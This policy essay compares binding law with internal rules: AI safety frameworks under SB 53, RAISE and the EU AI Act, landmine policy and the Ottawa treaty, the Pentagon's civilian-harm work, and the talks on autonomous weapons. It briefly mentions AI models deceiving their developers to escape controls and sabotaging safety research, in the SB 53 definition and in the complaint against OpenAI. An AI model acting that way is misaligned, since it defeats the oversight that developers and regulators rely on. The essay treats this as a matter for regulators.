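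California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and who makes sure the company follows the rules. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that involves certain dangers, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act is similar, after amendments brought it closer to SB 53.

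Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice and use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which is binding. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must find another way to show compliance.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
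| Who needs a framework | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Largely the same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who sees it | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
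| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle safety risks, and an anonymous channel | No special protection; general state labour law applies | EU whistleblower law, and a promise in the code not to retaliate |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's could reach $600 million. An American fine would hurt mainly through bad publicity. Only California's attorney general can seek the state's penalty, so customers and advocacy groups cannot sue under that part of the law.

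California's reporting duty is also narrower than it sounds, because most of what the law calls a critical safety incident involves death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a test, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under this law. The EU code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, seems to fit the incident better.

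### Can a company comply by promising less?

A law that makes companies follow their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until outside testers have failed to break its safeguards, and another promises to "consider" outside testing. If both release a model without the tests, only the first has broken its framework. The Supreme Court worried in *Caceres* that strict enforcement would also lead agencies to commit to less in their own rules.

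California requires a company's safety framework to address every subject on the state's list, and a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the law sets no minimum standard of safety and does not require anyone's consent to a weaker framework. New York's legislature passed a version of RAISE that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have applied regardless of a company's own framework, but later amendments removed it.

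Anthropic's response to SB 53 offers some evidence. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it. Two months later, it dropped the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. Keeping two documents lets a company state ambitious goals without making them legal duties, but it also makes those goals easier to abandon than the legal commitments.

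Anthropic gave reasons other than the law for dropping the pause, chiefly competition, and no public evidence shows that legal risk was decisive. The law may have led the company to put more in writing about cyberattacks, which California lists among catastrophic risks. The compliance framework covers them, while the voluntary policy has no threshold for hacking. The voluntary policy is also partly subject to the law, since SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

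The first prominent complaint under SB 53 was about unclear wording. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 and treated it as High for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such a model, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous, said that indirect tests suggested the model lacked this ability, and maintained that it had complied with the law.

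California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating, and no finding or penalty appears to have become public since, so it remains unsettled whether OpenAI broke the law. The case shows how much a company gains from writing the rule it must obey. OpenAI could explain what it had meant by the disputed sentence, and it can rewrite it before the next release. But without SB 53, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, and the company would have had less reason to explain how it read its own rule.

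The EU is better placed to deal with a framework that promises too little. Its AI Office can check whether the framework meets the AI Act's requirement to assess and reduce systemic risks, as well as whether the company followed the framework. The European Commission can demand changes, impose a fine or, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability. That gives officials considerable discretion, and they will need enough expertise to challenge a company's specialists.

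OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework will be a useful test of the California and EU systems. If OpenAI relaxes its rule on halting development of Critical models, California can require it to publish a justification, but only the EU could object that the new rule is too weak.

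## Have laws and treaties held better than internal policy?

Laws and treaties have generally lasted longer than internal policies, but they leave out much of the military and intelligence work where AI could do the most harm. The treaty banning antipersonnel landmines kept every member for more than 26 years, while American landmine policy reversed three times in under twelve years. An American statute has kept a Pentagon centre on civilian harm in existence, but the centre has lost most of the people who did the work. There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, so it is not known how well one would hold.

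### American landmine policy since 2014

Antipersonnel mines explode when anyone, soldier or civilian, touches or approaches them. Persistent mines can stay dangerous for decades, while non-persistent ones are designed to destroy or deactivate themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) traces how presidents have set the American rules on both. In 1996 President Clinton stopped the use of persistent mines outside the Korean demilitarised zone. In 2004 George W. Bush announced that the United States would not use persistent mines anywhere after 2010. Obama's 2014 policy also covered non-persistent mines, and presidents since then have disagreed mainly about those.

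| Date | American policy | Ottawa treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Obama ends production, and bans use outside the Korean Peninsula | Finland and Poland each finish destroying about a million mines or more |
| January 2020 | Trump cancels Obama's policy; commanders may use non-persistent mines anywhere | No member has left |
| June 2022 | Biden restores the ban | Ukraine, a member, has begun using mines against Russia's invasion |
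| November 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine as an exception | Ukraine accepts them, in breach of the treaty |
| December 2025 | Hegseth lifts the ban again | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania leave |
| Early 2026 | Hegseth's interim policy applies | Finland and Poland leave |

None of these American changes needed a vote in Congress. In September 2022 senior members of four congressional committees asked the Biden administration how many mines it would keep and what its new policy would cost, and they waited six months for an answer.

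In a Department of War (2025) memo issued on 2 December 2025, Hegseth argued that mines slow an attacker, steer enemy forces to where American weapons can hit them, and let fewer troops hold a position. The memo took whole sentences from the Department of Defense memo of 2020. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association replied, in the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, that the country faced no military threat "for which land mines are on balance useful". In the same article, ordnance experts warned that mines with self-deactivating features often fail.

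Under the interim policy, regional commanders can authorise non-persistent mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and tell the secretary afterwards. In 2020 a Pentagon official explained the same phrase by saying that "war is exceptional". American forces must still record where they lay mines and take feasible precautions to protect civilians, because the United States has joined an older and weaker treaty, the Amended Mines Protocol. Hegseth also kept the ban on persistent mines and a rule that every mine must destroy itself within 30 days, which in some respects goes beyond the protocol. That part of the policy has survived every change of president since Bush, probably because the military had little wish to use persistent mines.

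Hegseth's staff had 90 days, until early March 2026, to recommend a permanent policy. In April, Human Rights Watch was still asking him what the policy was, and whether American forces had scattered mines in Iran (*Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported on images of what appeared to be American anti-tank mines there, with no sign of antipersonnel mines. Neither Biden's ban nor the Ottawa treaty covers anti-tank mines.

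American practice has changed far less than the policy. The last known American use of an antipersonnel mine was by special operations troops in Afghanistan in 2002. Commanders were free to use non-persistent mines for most of the next twelve years, and again from 2020 to 2022, but are not known to have done so. The written ban therefore explains little of the restraint, which probably owed more to the weapon's reputation and a lack of military need.

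Biden's policy, described in the White House's *Changes to U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (2022), banned nearly all transfers of antipersonnel mines. Twenty-nine months later, when a need arose, his administration set part of that policy aside and announced that it would send mines to Ukraine.

### The Ottawa treaty's record

The Ottawa treaty, which took effect in March 1999, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Members cannot exempt themselves from any part of it and have four years to destroy their stocks. By late 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

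Many of those states might have scrapped old mines anyway, but Finland probably would not have. It has a long border with Russia, finished destroying its stock of a million mines in 2015, and now plans to make new ones. Finland gave up the weapon for a decade while still seeing a military use for it, which is better evidence of restraint than anything in the American record.

Leaving the treaty took longer than changing an American policy. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). All five governments had to get approval from their parliaments and then wait six months, whereas Hegseth's interim policy took effect at once.

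The treaty also keeps a state bound if it is at war when its six months' notice runs out, until that war ends. This rule is meant to hold members to the ban when they are most tempted to break it, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace. The five states that left were only 3% of the membership, but they were among those with the strongest reasons to want mines. They include every NATO member with a land border with Russia except Norway.

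Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty because it was already at war, so it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members rejected this at their meeting in December, since the treaty has no provision for suspension. But Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that they went no further than urging Ukraine to "further engage" with them. Ukraine had also missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stocks, and Greece had missed its 2008 deadline. Neither seems to have suffered much beyond criticism. The treaty therefore looks little stronger than an internal policy in the consequences it imposes.

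The treaty's coverage is also limited, because the United States, Russia and China never joined. The mine-clearance charity MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Myanmar, another non-member, had the most casualties for the third year running. The treaty has kept most of its members and still has 162, including three countries that joined recently, but it has had much less influence on the armies that use mines most.

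The treaty still has some effect on the states that left it. Finland and Poland have to rebuild an industry before they can lay mines in large numbers. The United States had an estimated 3 million antipersonnel mines in 2022, when Biden promised to destroy all those not needed to defend South Korea. Under Hegseth's memo, the Pentagon destroys only mines that are unsafe or don't work. Biden's policy could have had the same lasting effect as the treaty if officials had destroyed the mines while the policy was in force, but unlike the treaty, it set no deadline for doing so.

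### A civilian-harm office that its department no longer wanted

The Pentagon's work on civilian harm allows a closer comparison, because an internal policy and a statute covered much of the same work. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after the military mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. The defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a plan to prevent such mistakes and released it a year later. It added civilian-harm specialists to military commands and called for people whose job was to challenge assumptions about a target before a strike.

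In December 2023 the Pentagon turned much of the plan into Instruction 3000.17. The instruction required commands, among other things, to assess reports of civilian harm and decide whether an American operation had more likely than not caused it.

Congress put one part of the plan into law. The defence act of December 2022 requires the secretary to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence as the department's focal point on civilian harm. Its tasks include recommending guidance, collecting information on past incidents and sharing the lessons. The law does not set a minimum number of staff.

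Early in 2025, news organisations reported that Pentagon leaders intended to close the centre, along with a policy office that oversaw the plan. They could close the office themselves, but only Congress could abolish the centre, which survived in law. By the time the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, however, former staff were saying that most of the people working on civilian harm across the department had left or moved to other jobs. Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) reports that the January 2026 defence strategy dropped civilian harm as an explicit consideration.

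The law of war still requires commanders to take precautions, with or without a special centre, but the specialists were there to find out whether the precautions worked. They would also have been well placed to notice if targeting software kept making the same mistake.

The statute did give the centre some protection that the policy office lacked. A later secretary could rebuild it without asking Congress for permission, and lawmakers can ask why a legal duty is going undone. But a department can obey such a law while giving the office only a handful of people and no influence. Congress could prevent that by specifying staff numbers, access to strike planning or a protected budget, though these requirements would make the office harder to adapt, and Congress would have to check that they were met. People harmed by a strike abroad could hardly sue over an understaffed office in the United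 States, so the law depends almost entirely on whether Congress wants to enforce it.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

States agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that includes the Amended Mines Protocol. The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, but the principles are not binding.

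On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks, the members agreed to start drawing up an "international instrument" over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "elaborate". The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should clarify which weapons the law of war already forbids and which ones states could regulate.

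The members did not decide whether the result would be legally binding. Most of them wanted a binding agreement, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to American and Russian opposition. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the decision "watered-down". The decision is still more than the talks had produced before, because the members now have a text to write and a deadline, but the United States or Russia could presumably block that text too.

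The campaign against landmines got around this problem by leaving the CCW, where talks had produced only modest limits on mines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada worked with campaigners and a group of small and middle powers, and 122 countries signed in December 1997.

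Willing states could sign a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, but it would probably achieve less. The states that joined the Ottawa treaty owned tens of millions of mines, so their promises mattered even without the great powers. Many of the most advanced autonomous weapons will belong to countries that would stay out. Compliance would also be harder to check. An inspector can watch a country blow up its mines, and replacing them takes factories and years. A country that deletes the software that lets a drone choose its own targets can keep a copy and restore it in an afternoon.

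The general law of war applied throughout the talks, but no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons. In the United States, the main rule written for these weapons was Directive 3000.09, issued a year before states agreed to hold the talks. For more than a decade, the alternative to this internal policy was having no specific rule.

### What binding AI law leaves out

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious binding law on AI, but it does not apply to systems developed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. For example, a face recognition system that a company builds only for an intelligence service falls outside the act, but if the border police later use it for ordinary checks, the act applies to that use.

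The EU had a legal reason for this, because its treaties leave national security to each member state. Courts might have struck down an EU law regulating spy agencies. As a result, European governments, like the American one, limit their military and intelligence AI mainly through national law, the law of war and their own internal rules.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It was the first treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The United States signed the convention under Biden but has not ratified it, so is not bound by it. Ratification would add no restraint on autonomous weapons and probably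 little on intelligence work.

Binding rules for civilian AI have also been delayed. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

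The EU's new date for listed uses of AI is twenty months after American civilian agencies' deadline for high-impact AI. OMB could have moved its deadline by memorandum, but the Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which had to argue about the delay in public. The OMB memorandum is weaker than the EU law because it doesn't cover private companies or carry fines, but it is already in force, while the EU's duties for listed uses are not.

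### Do internal rules lead to law or replace it?

Supporters of internal policy argue that it helps prepare binding rules, because an organisation can test a rule and work out its wording first. The history of landmine policy offers some support for this. A few months after Clinton restricted persistent mines in 1996, his administration introduced a United Nations resolution calling for a binding ban. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that December, and governments finished the text of the Ottawa treaty in September 1997.

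But the United States did not join. Clinton wanted to keep mines in Korea, and the treaty allowed no exception. Obama and Biden followed most of its requirements outside Korea as a matter of policy, and said they were looking for alternatives that would eventually let the country join. When a reporter asked in June 2022 how that search was going, a State Department official referred the question to the Pentagon. Three years later the policy had ended and the United States still had not joined the treaty.

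Critics can therefore argue that the internal policy took the place of the treaty. It let two administrations claim most of the credit for a ban while keeping the option of allowing mines again, which Hegseth then took. But American officials also had a practical reason not to join. Treaty members may not help anyone else use mines, and the officials believed this would prevent US forces from defending South Korea alongside its army. The United States would probably have stayed outside the treaty even without the internal policy, and would then have had fewer limits on its use of mines.

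The same argument has been made about Directive 3000.09. In February 2023, three weeks after reissuing the directive, the United States launched a political declaration on the military use of AI, with similar provisions on testing, legal review and senior oversight. More than fifty countries have endorsed it. The declaration spread parts of the American approach to governments that may have had no policy of their own, but it is not binding, and it gave the United States something to offer instead of a treaty.

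American votes at the United Nations suggest that the directive itself has little influence. The United States supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and opposed another in 2025. The president had changed between the two votes, but the same version of the directive was in force for both.

When internal rules have become binding, someone other than their author has usually made them so. Congress did this with the Army's interrogation manual, and California did it with AI companies' safety frameworks. Both could act over the objections of the organisations that wrote the rules. Negotiators in Geneva have no such power over the United States, so a future agreement may well adopt the directive's wording without ever binding the Pentagon.
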